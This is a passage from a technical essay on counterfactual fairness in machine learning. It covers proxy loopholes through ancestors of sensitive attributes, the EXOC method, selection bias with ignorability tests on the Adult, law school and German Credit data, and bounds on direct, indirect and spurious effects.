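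On the Adult data, the audit without constraints suggested no discrimination by sex, but with high uncertainty. When the researchers ruled out arrows into sex, age, race and native country, the audit found with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women. Uncertainty about the graph itself increased, however, with entropy rising from 0.50 to 0.67. The constraint had excluded some arrows that the algorithm had drawn with high confidence but that made no causal sense, and the arrows that replaced them had lower confidence. Presumably the graphs now consistently showed sex influencing the other variables, and differed mainly in the routes.

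## Sensitive attributes with measured causes

The audit of the Adult data ruled out arrows into sex, age, race and native country, but this is easier to justify for age and sex than for native country. Age depends only on date of birth, and sex at birth is close to random. Native country depends on where a person's parents lived.

Religion also has obvious causes. Most people take theirs from their family, and Zuo and colleagues suggest that place of origin may influence it too. A child's race depends on the parents' races. Fawkes and colleagues hold that nothing causes gender or "many disabilities", but people acquire other disabilities during their lives. If a scaffolder injures his back in a fall at work, a dataset that records his occupation contains a cause of his disability.

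Researchers draw the link between race and place in opposite directions. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* has an arrow from a defendant's birthplace to their race, and suggests historical segregation as the reason. In an example about predicting crime, Kusner and colleagues also cite segregated housing, but they draw the arrow from race to the neighbourhood where someone lives. Under the non-descendant lemma, a predictor may use birthplace in the first graph but not neighbourhood in the second.

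The arrow from birthplace to race is hard to take literally, because moving a pregnant woman to another town would not change her child's ancestry. More plausibly, the parents' race influences both the child's race and where the child is born. In that case, birthplace would still not be a descendant of the child's race, so the lemma would still permit a predictor to use it.

### The loophole in numbers

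Let P be parental origin, which is 0 for half the population and 1 for the other half. The sensitive attribute A is religion. People with P = 1 have a 90% chance of having A = 1, and people with P = 0 have a 10% chance. A lender approves everyone with P = 1 and refuses everyone else.

As with the lender who approved everyone born in the north, changing an applicant's religion never changes the decision, so the rule satisfies even the strict version of counterfactual fairness. Yet by Bayes' rule,

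P(P = 1 | A = 1) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

The lender therefore approves 90% of one religious group and 10% of the other. The 80% rule would require the lower rate to be at least 72%.

In the extreme case where parental origin completely determines religion, approving people by origin would give every applicant the same decision as approving them by religion. Approval by origin would still be counterfactually fair, because the intervention cuts the link between origin and religion before the two worlds are compared.

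Splitting the gap between the groups into two parts shows what the definition misses. Let Ŷ(a) be the prediction after setting A to a. Then

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)
= [P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ(0) = 1 | A = 1)]
+ [P(Ŷ(0) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ(0) = 1 | A = 0)]

The first bracket is the average effect of A on predictions for people in group 1, and counterfactual fairness makes it zero. The second compares the two groups under the same value of A. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* calls this the spurious effect and attributes it to common causes such as birthplace. For the lender, the spurious effect is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, the whole gap. Counterfactual fairness does not limit this effect, though ignorability would make it zero.

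The lender can exploit this without knowing parental origin. Suppose parental origin also influences the neighbourhood where someone grew up, N, and grandparents' origin, G, influences parental origin. Assume each variable has two equally common categories, and that the variables in each of these pairs match for 90% of people. The table shows the results when the lender approves people according to each variable.

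| Approve if | Approved, A = 1 | Approved, A = 0 | Fair if only A is sensitive? | Fair if A and P are sensitive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 100% | 0% | No | No |
| P = 1 | 90% | 10% | Yes | No |
| N = 1 | 82% | 18% | Yes | No |
| G = 1 | 82% | 18% | Yes | Yes |
| A coin lands heads | 50% | 50% | Yes | Yes |

### The same loophole in photographs

Jung and colleagues similarly measured how much each of their classifiers for blond hair relied on hair length. They edited hair length as well as apparent sex and counted how many answers changed.

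| Training | Answers that change with sex | Answers that change with hair length | Largest gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 15.3% | 47.1 points |
| For counterfactual fairness | 2.5% | 20.4% | 51.0 points |
| For both standards | 4.4% | 10.9% | 13.2 points |

Jung and colleagues suggest that sex and hair length are both shortcuts, or easy clues to whether someone is blond, and that a model that can't use one relies more on the other. The classifier in the third row learned to respond internally to both versions of a photograph with the average of an ordinary classifier's responses to the two. This lowered accuracy from 95.5% to 93.1%.

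They also tested the explanation on pictures of animals and vehicles, using one kind of distortion as the sensitive attribute and another as the correlated feature. As they made the two distortions occur together more often, training for counterfactual fairness produced larger gaps between the groups. At one setting, this training cut the share of answers that changed with the sensitive distortion from 17.9% to 2.1% but raised the gap from 27.5 to 33.2 points.

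Their theorem explains why the third kind of training works. Among people with the same true label, a counterfactually fair classifier's gap between groups is at most the largest change that the correlated feature can cause in its predictions, averaged over the features that reflect the label. A classifier that ignores hair length therefore cannot use it to treat men and women differently.

### Must the ancestors be sensitive too?

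Kusner and colleagues acknowledged that counterfactual fairness allows a predictor to use a parent of A. They wrote that if this seems counterintuitive, the fault lies with the choice of sensitive attributes rather than the definition, and that one should "typically" expect the set of sensitive attributes to include the ancestors of its members. If parental origin were also declared sensitive, the lender's rule would not be counterfactually fair.

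Fawkes and colleagues read this passage as "an explicit requirement", arguing that a modeller could otherwise use the causes of the sensitive attribute to discriminate. Zuo and colleagues used it to argue that the sensitive attribute will usually be a root node. That does not quite follow, because if religion and place of origin are both sensitive, there is still an arrow from origin to religion, even if no arrow enters the pair from outside. Zuo and colleagues' result about partly directed graphs can still apply, but the modeller must discard everything that either attribute influences.

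Silva replies that ancestral closure "was never a fundamental property of counterfactual fairness". He says that the disputed paragraph came out of a discussion with reviewers at a 2017 conference, and takes responsibility for its confusing wording. He writes that its heading should have said that predictors may use ancestors of A. He thinks a modeller can look at the causal graph and then add some ancestors to the sensitive set, or none, or variables that are not ancestors. He sees this choice as a value judgement that no automated procedure should make.

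Silva's reading of the 2017 text is better, because the definition takes the set of sensitive attributes as given and the word "typically" does not state a requirement. Fawkes and colleagues also point out that most published causal graphs satisfy closure, but Silva answers that those papers were introducing new ideas and kept their examples simple.

Closure is most persuasive as a requirement when the ancestor is the same trait a generation earlier, as with the lender who uses parental origin or one who uses a mother's race. It is much less persuasive when the ancestor is a different kind of fact. If A is an acquired disability and P is an occupation that involves heavy lifting, the graph has the same shape, so closure makes occupation sensitive too. A lender restricted to non-descendants could then use neither an applicant's occupation nor their income, since occupation influences income.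 Few people would think that asking about income discriminates against disabled applicants merely because some jobs cause injuries. A causal graph does not record whether an ancestor is the same kind of trait, which supports Silva's view that someone has to make a judgement.

Closure also has no natural stopping point. In the table, when parental origin is declared sensitive, the lender can still use grandparents' origin, which leaves a gap of 64 percentage points. If each generation matches the next for 90% of people, the gap shrinks by only a fifth per generation, to 51 points for great-grandparents and 41 for the generation before them. Full closure would require data on every earlier generation. Plecko and Bareinboim make this objection in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), where they call closure a very stringent requirement that is hard to verify in practice. They also object that closure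 rules out spurious effects by construction, and argue that an analysis of redlining, the practice of denying loans to people in certain, often minority, neighbourhoods, needs to allow for associations that history has created.

Silva's more permissive position also has a drawback, because a rule can satisfy the definition even when the modeller has chosen the sensitive set badly. A lender who lists only religion as sensitive can truthfully call the 90%-to-10% rule counterfactually fair. One safeguard is to test demographic parity as well, look for the source of any gap and decide whether to treat that source as sensitive.

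Methods that assume A has no ancestors, such as CLAIRE, would close the loophole by accident. Applied to the lender's data, they would wrongly treat parental origin as an effect of A instead of a cause, and so would try to remove its influence on the predictions.

### EXOC: adding a hidden cause

*Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables* changes the causal graph instead of the list of sensitive attributes. The paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, presents a method called EXOC ("exogenous causal reasoning"). Its developers object to the usual assumption that nothing influences the sensitive attribute. Their counterexample is that one can deduce the distribution of race from where a population lives.

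EXOC builds on Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 law school model, where K stands for knowledge. It adds two unmeasured variables, here called H and C.

- The auxiliary node, H, influences both the sensitive attribute A and the outcome Y. It replaces the direct arrow from A to Y, giving A ← H → Y.
- The control node, C, is a descendant of Y. Its purpose is to steer the training.

The training procedure estimates K, H and C from the records by minimising

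L = L_ELBO + γ · R(average of ‖H − C‖²)

The first term is a standard loss for models with unmeasured variables, and it falls as the model fits the records better. The second term pulls H towards C. R rescales this term so that both terms start at a similar size, and γ sets its weight. EXOC's developers argue that a larger γ makes H explain A better and Y worse, which improves fairness but reduces accuracy.

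In practice, γ adjusts the tradeoff between fairness and accuracy. On synthetic law school data, raising it from 1 to 2 reduced measured unfairness from 3.9 to 2.8 and increased prediction error (RMSE) from 0.875 to 0.909.

The theoretical argument for H is less convincing. For a linear model with normally distributed variables, EXOC's developers compare two bounds on how far the outcome can move when A changes by an amount Δ:

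- without H: |αΔ| + 3√2 · |β|σ_K
- with H: 3√(2(α̃²σ_H² + β̃²σ_K²))

Here α and β are the effects of A and K on the outcome in the original model, α̃ and β̃ are the effects of H and K in the new one, and σ_K and σ_H are standard deviations. The developers conclude that the second bound is smaller, but this depends on the values of these terms. If αΔ, βσ_K, α̃σ_H and β̃σ_K all equal 1, the bounds are about 5.2 and 6.0, so adding H makes the bound larger. As the developers acknowledge, the bounds describe the outcome instead of the prediction. A predictor that uses only K has no αΔ term to remove.

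### How EXOC performed

The developers of EXOC compared it with CLAIRE and with the knowledge-based predictor, which they call Fair-K, on the law school and Adult data, with race as the sensitive attribute. Unfairness in the table is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the distribution of predictions moves when race changes.

| Predictor | Law school RMSE | Law school unfairness | Adult accuracy | Adult unfairness |
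|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.940 | 0 | 72.4% | 0 |
| Full | 0.883 | 82.7 | 79.1% | 6.99 |
| Unaware | 0.917 | 12.4 | 80.0% | 2.43 |
| Fair-K | 0.904 | 3.98 | 72.7% | 1.62 |
| CLAIRE | 0.910 | 4.10 | 73.7% | 1.67 |
| EXOC | 0.902 | 3.88 | 74.8% | 1.58 |

EXOC did better than Fair-K and CLAIRE in every column, but mostly by small margins. On the law school data, it beat Fair-K by 0.002 in error and 0.10 in unfairness, which is less than the variation between runs (about 0.005 and 0.25 respectively). On the Adult data, it was 1.1 percentage points more accurate than CLAIRE, which is more than the variation of about 0.4. EXOC also did better on the Adult data by a second distance measure, scoring 3.9 against 4.4 for Fair-K and 5.1 for CLAIRE. However, it was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than predicting the same outcome for everyone.

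### Does the hidden cause reopen the loophole?

Like parental origin in the lending example, H in EXOC's graph influences A, and A does not influence it. EXOC's developers argue that H improves fairness because it is not a descendant of the sensitive attribute. But a predictor that used H could be counterfactually fair and still favour one group. If H matched A for 90% of people, approving applicants according to H would again accept 90% of one group and 10% of the other. A larger γ could make this worse, since it is meant to make H more predictive of A.

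In one passage, the final predictor is a function of knowledge (K) alone, which would keep H out of the predictions. But according to the same passage, unmeasured variables can influence both K and race. K can then carry information about race into the predictions, and the definition would permit this.

The fairness scores cannot settle this directly, because they depend on how the developers generated counterfactual records. Their appendix describes a generator that works like CLAIRE's, using a summary of each record that should be independent of race. The scoring therefore assumes that race is a root node with no hidden common causes, which contradicts EXOC's graph.

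In the lending example, to make each group resemble the other, a generator of this kind would have to change the parental origin of at least 80% of applicants when it changed their religion. It would then score the lender's rule as very unfair, even though the rule is counterfactually fair in the true graph. The score therefore behaves much like a test of demographic parity. EXOC's low scores are some evidence that its predictions did not exploit the loophole much on these two datasets, but not that EXOC is counterfactually fair when race has causes, because the scoring procedure assumes it has none. Testing fairness in that case would require data with a known cause of the attribute, such as simulated records that include parental origin.

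## Selected samples and how they break the assumption

Sex at birth has no obvious cause in a dataset, unlike religion or an acquired disability, so the loophole hardly arises for it. But even an attribute with no causes can be statistically dependent on the background variables in a dataset when both affect selection, which determines which members of a population enter the data.

### An example with job applicants

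Suppose ability is uniformly distributed from 0 to 10 among both men and women, and a person's test score equals their ability. Men apply for a job if their ability is at least 4. Women, perhaps because they expect worse treatment, apply only if theirs is at least 6.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the population | 5 | 5 |
| Share who apply | 60% | 40% |
| Average score among applicants | 7 | 8 |

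In this example, sex has no causes and no effect on scores. But sex and ability both influence whether someone applies, which makes applying a collider, so in a sample of applicants, knowing someone's sex gives information about their ability.

A modeller who has only the applicants' records and assumes that sex is a root node with no hidden common causes will conclude that being a woman adds one point to the score. Once the modeller subtracts that point, a woman who scored 8 gets the same prediction as a man who scored 7, and she ranks below a man who scored 7.5 although she is more able than he is. The raw score was already counterfactually fair, and subtracting the point made it unfair.

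Percentile matching also pairs the woman who scored 8 with a man who scored 7, and a woman who scored 6 with a man who scored 4. Its model is X = 4 + 6V for men and X = 6 + 4V for women, with V uniform from 0 to 1 in both sexes. This model fits the applicants' scores perfectly, so no test of fit on the applicants alone can reveal the mistake.

### Modelling only the people selected

Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection*, give a general way to model a selected group. They keep the equations for the whole population but replace the distribution of the background variables with their distribution among the people selected. If this makes background variables dependent, they draw a double-headed edge, the usual symbol for a hidden common cause.

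The main example is a car that starts only if its battery is charged and its starter works. Battery and starter faults are independent across all cars, but a mechanic sees only cars that failed to start. If one of those has a charged battery, its starter must be broken. A model of these cars alone still correctly predicts what charging a battery will do.

Chen and colleagues warn against intervening on ancestors of selection, such as sex in the applicant example, where sex does not affect scores but does affect who applies. Suppose the sexes are equally common in the population. If all the current applicants had been women, their average score would still be 7.4. If everyone in the population had been a woman, only people with an ability of at least 6 would have applied, and the applicants' average score would be 8. The corresponding averages for men are 7.4 and 7.

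Counterfactual fairness concerns the fixed group. No experiment can change people's sex after they have applied, which is one reason Chen and colleagues prefer to rule out such interventions in a model of the selected group.

### When the usual kind of model can be right

Fawkes and colleagues develop the selection argument with the law school data. Ignorability among applicants would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, they would as a group have looked like the women who applied. It would also mean that all of them would still have gone to college and taken the LSAT. Fawkes and colleagues suspect that some would have been put off a legal career. They add that most men at college in the 1950s would probably not have gone if they had been born female, so they would have had no GPA to compare.

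The formal argument uses sex at birth as the attribute and makes the favourable assumption that, in the whole country, it has no causes and is independent of the other background variables. Fawkes and colleagues say that if even this is false, their case is stronger, because ignorability then fails in every population.

Let S = 1 for people in the dataset, and let X\*(a) be the features a person would truly have if A were set to a. Call a causal model standard if A has no ancestors and all the background variables are independent. Fawkes and colleagues prove that some standard model of the dataset gives the true counterfactuals exactly when

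X\*(a) is independent of A given S = 1, for every a.

They call this ignorability under selection. The condition is necessary because every standard model implies ignorability in the data it describes. To prove that it is also sufficient, they build a model whose background variables are each person's true features under every value of A. The person's actual value of A determines which set of features appears.

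A second result restates the condition in terms of selection:

P(S(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a) = P(S(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a′)

Here S(a) indicates whether the person would enter the data if A were set to a. Each side of the equation is a person's chance of selection divided by the average chance in a group. For a woman who scored 8 in the applicant example, the left side is 1/0.4 = 2.5 and the right side is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7. The equation fails, so no standard model of the applicants has the right counterfactuals.

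### Three ways to defend a standard model

Fawkes and colleagues ask anyone who uses a standard model to defend at least one of three claims.

- There is no selection, as in a census.
- Selection does not depend on the attribute and the features in the way that creates the problem. A random sample meets this condition.
- Selection depends on them, but the resulting associations cancel exactly.

The last claim violates faithfulness. Fawkes and colleagues acknowledge that cancellation can happen for a reason, for example when a policy aims to offset an existing effect, but they find it hard to see how anyone could argue for it in a fairness problem. They also see no reason to trust a standard model for law school applicants, because the applicants are neither the whole population nor a random sample of it.

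The last defence is more plausible than they suggest when selection happens in separate steps. Suppose a job advertisement reaches 60% of men and 40% of women, regardless of ability, and everyone who sees it and has an ability of at least 5 applies. Sex and ability both affect who applies, yet average ability is 7.5 among both male and female applicants. For a woman who scored 8, both sides of the equation equal 2. Chen and colleagues similarly find that handling selection steps one at a time can give a graph with fewer edges than combining them.

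This defence works here because sex does not affect the score. If it did, a cutoff on the score alone would generally break ignorability. In the usual model of the law school case, sex influences both the GPA and the LSAT, so separate steps would not be enough.

### A test that can reject every standard model

The selection equation also gives a test. A probability cannot exceed 1, so if ignorability under selection holds, nobody in group a can have a chance of selection above

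P(S = 1 | A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a′).

By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals

[P(A = a | S = 1) · P(A = a′)] / [P(A = a′ | S = 1) · P(A = a)].

An auditor can therefore calculate this limit from each group's share of the dataset and of the population. In the original applicant example, the limit for women is 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67. Women with an ability of 8 are certain to apply, so the test rejects every standard model.

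Fawkes and colleagues calculated the limit for women in three datasets.

| Dataset | Women in the data | Women in the population | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 33% | 50.9% | 0.475 |
| Law school | 43.8% | 49.7% | 0.753 or 0.789 |
| German Credit | 31% | about 52% | 0.421 |

The law school limit is 0.753 in their main table and 0.789 in the calculation in their appendix.

Only the Adult data are shown to break the assumption. Their compilers selected census records by fixed rules, such as positive working hours and yearly earnings above $100. Every woman in those records who met the rules entered the dataset, so her chance of selection was 1, well above 0.475. No standard model can therefore give the true counterfactuals for sex in these data.

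The other two datasets would require estimating how likely women with particular features were to be selected, which Fawkes and colleagues do not do. They also stress that passing the test is not good evidence for a standard model.

The Adult result undermines many of the fairness scores from experiments on that dataset, including those for symmetric representations and CF-ICG, because the counterfactuals for sex came from causal models with no arrows into sex. The test does not measure the size of the error, so those scores could still be roughly right.

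The problem extends to definitions that count only the effects of sex along certain paths, because the usual methods for estimating those effects also need independent background variables. Fawkes and colleagues note that two published experiments of this kind used the Adult data. The Berkeley admissions data raise a similar concern because, according to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, the commonly used dataset covers only the six largest of 85 departments. That paper had already found that the data cannot show whether admissions were fair if hidden common causes are possible. Allowing for selection adds more possible models, so the data still cannot show this.

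Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of the formal argument, because they would not assume ignorability for race even before selection.

### Could these counterfactuals mean something else?

A defender of standard models might say that they answer a different but still useful causal question. Fawkes and colleagues consider two candidates.

One question is how a person's data would differ if their sex were different, given that they would have entered the data either way. In the applicant example, this limits the comparison to people with an ability of at least 6, who would apply whether they were men or women. Both sexes in this group average 8, so the one-point "effect" in the standard model is still wrong. In real data, nobody can identify this group without strong assumptions. Medical trials have the same difficulty when some patients die before the trial ends, since nobody knows who would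 have survived under both treatments.

The other question is what an applicant's data would look like if their sex had changed at the moment of selection. Their GPA and LSAT score already exist by then, so they should stay fixed. Changing only the entry for sex would therefore answer this question without a causal model of grades.

*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) uses a condition called subset ignorability, which is weaker than the sequential ignorability often assumed when researchers divide an effect into paths. Subset ignorability suits questions about how decision-makers treat the people who reach them. Counterfactual fairness also tries to account for what happened to those people earlier, which is difficult when the sample is selected.

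Fawkes and colleagues conclude that a predictor built from an unsuitable standard model guarantees only demographic parity in the selected data, with no further causal meaning. That guarantee holds only if the model fits the data. Subtracting one point from the women's scores equalises the averages but not the distributions, because the corrected scores run from 5 to 9 for women and from 4 to 10 for men. Percentile matching equalises the distributions too.

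### The exceptional applicant

Fawkes and colleagues also describe a law school applicant who can study for only half as long as other people because of a disability. Someone who still earned good enough grades to apply is probably exceptional, and would have done exceptionally well without the disability. A standard model matches the average disabled applicant with the average applicant who has no disability, so it doesn't account for what she overcame.

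Silva finds this objection puzzling. Let X₁ be the score a person would get with the disability and X₀ the score without it. Silva assumes that the disability never raises anyone's score, so X₀ ≥ X₁, and that the prediction never falls when either score rises, as in λ₁X₁ + λ₀X₀ with positive weights.

Suppose a disabled applicant and a non-disabled applicant both scored x. The disabled applicant has X₁ = x and X₀ ≥ x, and the other has X₀ = x and X₁ ≤ x. Both of the disabled applicant's potential scores are at least as high as the other applicant's, so her prediction is too. If the disability lowers scores, her prediction is strictly higher.

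Silva's proof is correct, but it compares people with equal scores, whereas Fawkes and colleagues are concerned with the size of the correction. Suppose talent is uniform from 0 to 10 in both groups, the score equals talent for people without the disability, and the disability lowers the score by 3 points. Everyone who scores at least 4 applies. The average score is then 7 for applicants without the disability and 5.5 for disabled applicants.

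| Disabled applicant who scored 5.5 | Score without the disability |
|---|---|
| True model | 8.5 |
| Standard model fitted to applicants | 7 |

The standard model estimates that the disability lowers scores by only 1.5 points, because less talented disabled people never applied. It still ranks this applicant above a non-disabled applicant who scored 5.5, as Silva's argument requires. But it ranks her below one who scored 8, whom she would have outscored without the disability.

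The choice between them therefore depends on whether the model includes the link between disability and talent that selection creates. If it does, counterfactual fairness recognises the exceptional applicant, as Silva says. If the modeller assumes ignorability among applicants, the correction can be too small even when both of Silva's monotonicity assumptions hold, because they determine the correction's direction but not its size.

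Assuming monotonicity sometimes exposes a bad model. If the disability lowered scores by one point and disabled people applied only with scores of at least 8, they would average 8.5, and a standard model would imply that the disability raises scores. A modeller who had assumed in advance that it cannot raise them would know that something was wrong.

Silva agrees that selection is extremely important, but thinks Fawkes and colleagues should also have discussed how it can change between training and use. Their disagreement over ancestral closure does not affect the selection argument, because ignorability fails in the applicant example even though sex has no ancestors there.

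Silva thinks another objection is better motivated. The applicant will still have the disability at law school, so a school that relies on a prediction averaged over both worlds may admit her to a course where she is less likely to graduate. He suggests institutions could share the burden of failure, for example by making it easy to transfer to a more suitable course.

### Correcting for selection

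Most research on correcting for selection concerns average effects or predictions in general settings. A correction for counterfactual fairness would also need to specify how each person's features would change if their sensitive attribute were different. *Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias* (2025) comes closer to fairness than most, with an application to disparities in who gets onto the liver transplant waiting list.

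The simplest corrections reweight the data. He, Wang and Li (2025), in *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic*, study experiments whose participants do not represent the population. In their example, severely ill patients have a 70% chance of joining a drug trial and mildly ill patients a 30% chance, though the two groups are equally common. If severity Z accounts for the whole link between joining and the outcome a patient would have under treatment x, then

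P(Y(x) = y) = Σ P(Y(x) = y | Z = z, S = 1) · P(Z = z)

where the sum runs over all values of z. If the drug cured 60% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones, the trial would show a 66% cure rate, but the formula would give the correct 70%.

Reweighting requires a causal graph that shows what influences selection, population figures for Z, and data that include some people of every kind. It could not recover the women with ability below 6 in the applicant example, because none of them applied.

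Reweighting also fails if selection depends on something unmeasured that affects the outcome. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports a simulation of prediction intervals designed to contain the true value 90% of the time. Among the kinds of cases least likely to be selected, the intervals contained it only 43.1% of the time after reweighting with the true selection probabilities, compared with 88.9% using a Heckman correction, which models selection and the outcome together.

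The Heckman method needs information about the people who were not selected. In practice it also needs an instrument, a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. For job applicants, this might be whether a recruiter happened to visit their college. Without an instrument, 8 of 13 models fitted to real data gave a correlation of exactly 1 or −1 between the unmeasured influences on selection and on the outcome, a sign that the method had failed. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) relies instead on normally distributed data and on measured proxies for selection. Its example is a bank that sees defaults only among people it lent to.

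Another approach is to assume something about the shape of the distribution. *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) proves that selected data determine the average effect in the whole population exactly when any two permitted models with different average effects also produce different selected data. This can hold even when the selection rule is unknown. For instance, if the population follows a bell curve, the part above a cutoff determines the rest. The result still requires that the treatment and outcome have no hidden common causes. Unbiased outside data on people's features would allow weaker assumptions about the distributions.

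Predictors can be easier to carry over from a selected sample to the population than causal conclusions. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that the best predictor in the selected data is also the best in the population if, once the predictor's inputs are known, selection gives no further information about the outcome. Its average accuracy can still differ between the two, because the population contains a different mix of people.

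All these corrections assume that a population has already been chosen. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) found selection bias in 85% of the benchmark datasets it examined. It notes that a company can treat its applicants equally after its reputation has already driven women away. Equal treatment of applicants is then little evidence of fairness to the women who might have applied.

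Even if the selection process is unknown, an auditor can bound the share of the population whose decision would change if A were changed. If a share q of the population is missing from the data, and changing A would alter the decision for a share r of the people in the data, then the share for the whole population must lie between (1 − q)r and (1 − q)r + q. In the applicant example, half the population never applies, so changing A could alter the decision for up to 50% of the population even if it would not alter the decision for any applicant.

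## Measuring fairness when hidden causes are allowed

An auditor can also accept bounds instead of an exact value when the sensitive attribute A may share hidden common causes with other variables. Ignorability then fails, so one group's records no longer show what the other group would have looked like, and nobody can compute the counterfactual from data alone. Part of the gap between the groups is also not an effect of A, so researchers measuring fairness first separate A's effects from the rest of the gap.

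### The standard fairness model

Plecko and Bareinboim provide a template for this in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, which they call the standard fairness model. It sorts the variables into four groups:

- A, the sensitive attribute
- Z, covariates that A does not influence, such as age or region of birth
- M, mediators that A may influence, such as education
- Y, the outcome or decision under examination

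A and Z may both influence M, and all three may influence Y. A double-headed arrow between A and Z allows them to share hidden causes. The modeller does not have to draw arrows between variables within Z or within M, so the template requires much less knowledge than a full causal graph. In the COMPAS court records, for example, A could be race, Z could be age and sex, and M could be the defendant's earlier offences and current charge.

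The no-ancestor assumption would remove the double-headed edge, which represents hidden common causes of the sensitive attribute A and the recorded covariates Z. The standard fairness model keeps this edge but allows no other hidden common causes. Hidden causes of A can therefore affect the decision only through A itself or Z, so ignorability still holds among people with the same Z.

Sorting the variables requires a causal judgement. Plecko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a covariate in Z, but Kusner and colleagues draw an arrow from race to neighbourhood, which would make zip code a mediator.

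### Splitting a gap into three effects

Let Y(a, M(a′)) be the decision a person would get if the decision-maker treated them as a member of group a while their mediators took the values they would have in group a′. Let Y(a) be the decision when both match, so Y(a) = Y(a, M(a)). For an approval, Y = 1, the gap between the groups is

P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0) = direct + indirect + spurious

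where

- direct = P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y(0, M(1)) = 1 | A = 1)
- indirect = P(Y(0, M(1)) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 1)
- spurious = P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 0)

These definitions refine the earlier two-part split of a gap. The spurious effect is unchanged, and the direct and indirect effects add up to the average effect of A on group 1, which is zero under counterfactual fairness.

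Suppose A is religion, Z is being born in the north, and M is having a degree. In group 1, 80% were born in the north, against 20% in group 0. Religion raises the chance of a degree from 30% to 50%. A lender's approval rate is

0.2 + 0.05A + 0.3M + 0.2Z

Starting from group 1 and changing one thing at a time gives the three effects.

| Who is considered | Approved | Difference from the row above |
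|---|---|---|
| Group 1 as it is | 56% | |
| Group 1, if the lender treated them as group 0 | 51% | 5 points (direct) |
| Group 1, if their education also changed | 45% | 6 points (indirect) |
| Group 0 as it is | 33% | 12 points (spurious) |

The groups differ by 23 points, and more than half of that comes from region. Under the standard fairness model, an analyst can calculate every row from the data. The second row, for instance, is

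Σ P(Y = 1 | A = 0, m, z) · P(m | A = 1, z) · P(z | A = 1)

where the sum runs over all values of m and z.

### When the common cause is missing from the data

Now suppose the dataset has no column for region. Among people with the same education, the approval rate is 17 points higher in group 1. An analyst who assumes no hidden common causes will call all 17 points a direct effect of religion, although the true direct effect is 5 points.

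The error can be much larger. To find the total effect of religion on group 1, the analyst needs to know what share of its members would have been approved with the other religion. If a hidden cause of unlimited strength can affect both religion and the lender's decisions, that share could be anything from 0% to 100%. Since the lender actually approved 56% of the group, the effect lies somewhere between −44 and 56 percentage points.

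This interval is always 100 points wide and contains zero, no matter how many records there are. A method that allows such hidden causes therefore needs further assumptions to determine fairness.

### Bounds for a person with a given record

Bounds can be necessary even without hidden common causes if a person's record includes descendants of A. Wu, Zhang and Wu prove in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm* (2019) that the data cannot determine counterfactual fairness if and only if at least one of those descendants also influences the prediction.

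Suppose a lender approves 60% of women with high grades, 80% of men with high grades and 30% of men with low grades. A woman with high grades might have had high or low grades as a man. Her chance of approval as a man is therefore between 30% and 80%, so changing her sex would change her chance by between −30 and 20 points. If the lender instead approved 70% of men with low grades, the change would be between 10 and 20 points, which would establish unfairness. The bounds are narrow when the prediction depends little on the variables that A influences.

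The user supplies data, a causal graph, the features that define a record, and a tolerance τ. If both bounds are within τ of zero, the predictor is fair for people with that record. If both are above τ or both are below −τ, it is unfair. Otherwise, the data are not enough to determine whether it is fair. Wu, Zhang and Wu tested this method with τ = 0.05 on simulated data with four possible records.

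| Record | Bounds | True effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 to 0.399 | 0.328 | Unfair |
| 2 | 0.177 to 0.471 | 0.467 | Unfair |
| 3 | −0.082 to 0.147 | −0.038 | Undecided |
| 4 | 0.145 to 0.374 | 0.145 | Unfair |

The bounds contained the true value each time and settled three of the four cases. The method can also adjust an existing classifier until its bounds fall within the tolerance. On the Adult census data, the adjusted logistic regression was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 66.9% for a model restricted to non-descendants and 77.2% for an unconstrained one.

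These bounds assume that no variables, including A, share a hidden cause. *PC-Fairness* (2019) drops that assumption. It computes bounds by optimisation, searching all the causal models that fit the data and the graph for the largest and smallest effects. This works even when a hidden cause influences both A and the decision, but for the lender without the region column it could only return the interval from −44 to 56.

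### Hidden causes in the COMPAS records

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (October 2025) applies a related idea to COMPAS risk scores. The user supplies categorical data and some background knowledge, and a discovery algorithm produces a candidate graph that may contain hidden common causes, including causes of A.

The hidden variables can take any form, but there are only finitely many possible patterns of response to the recorded variables. So the method can replace each hidden variable with one that has a limited number of values. With four linked yes-or-no variables, 17 values are enough. The method then draws thousands of models that fit the data, calculates the effect in each, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

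The table shows the results for the chance of a high risk score, in percentage points. The signs follow the definitions above.

| Comparison | Gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American defendants and all others | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Over 30 and under 30 | −20.2 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
| Men and women | 6.3 | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

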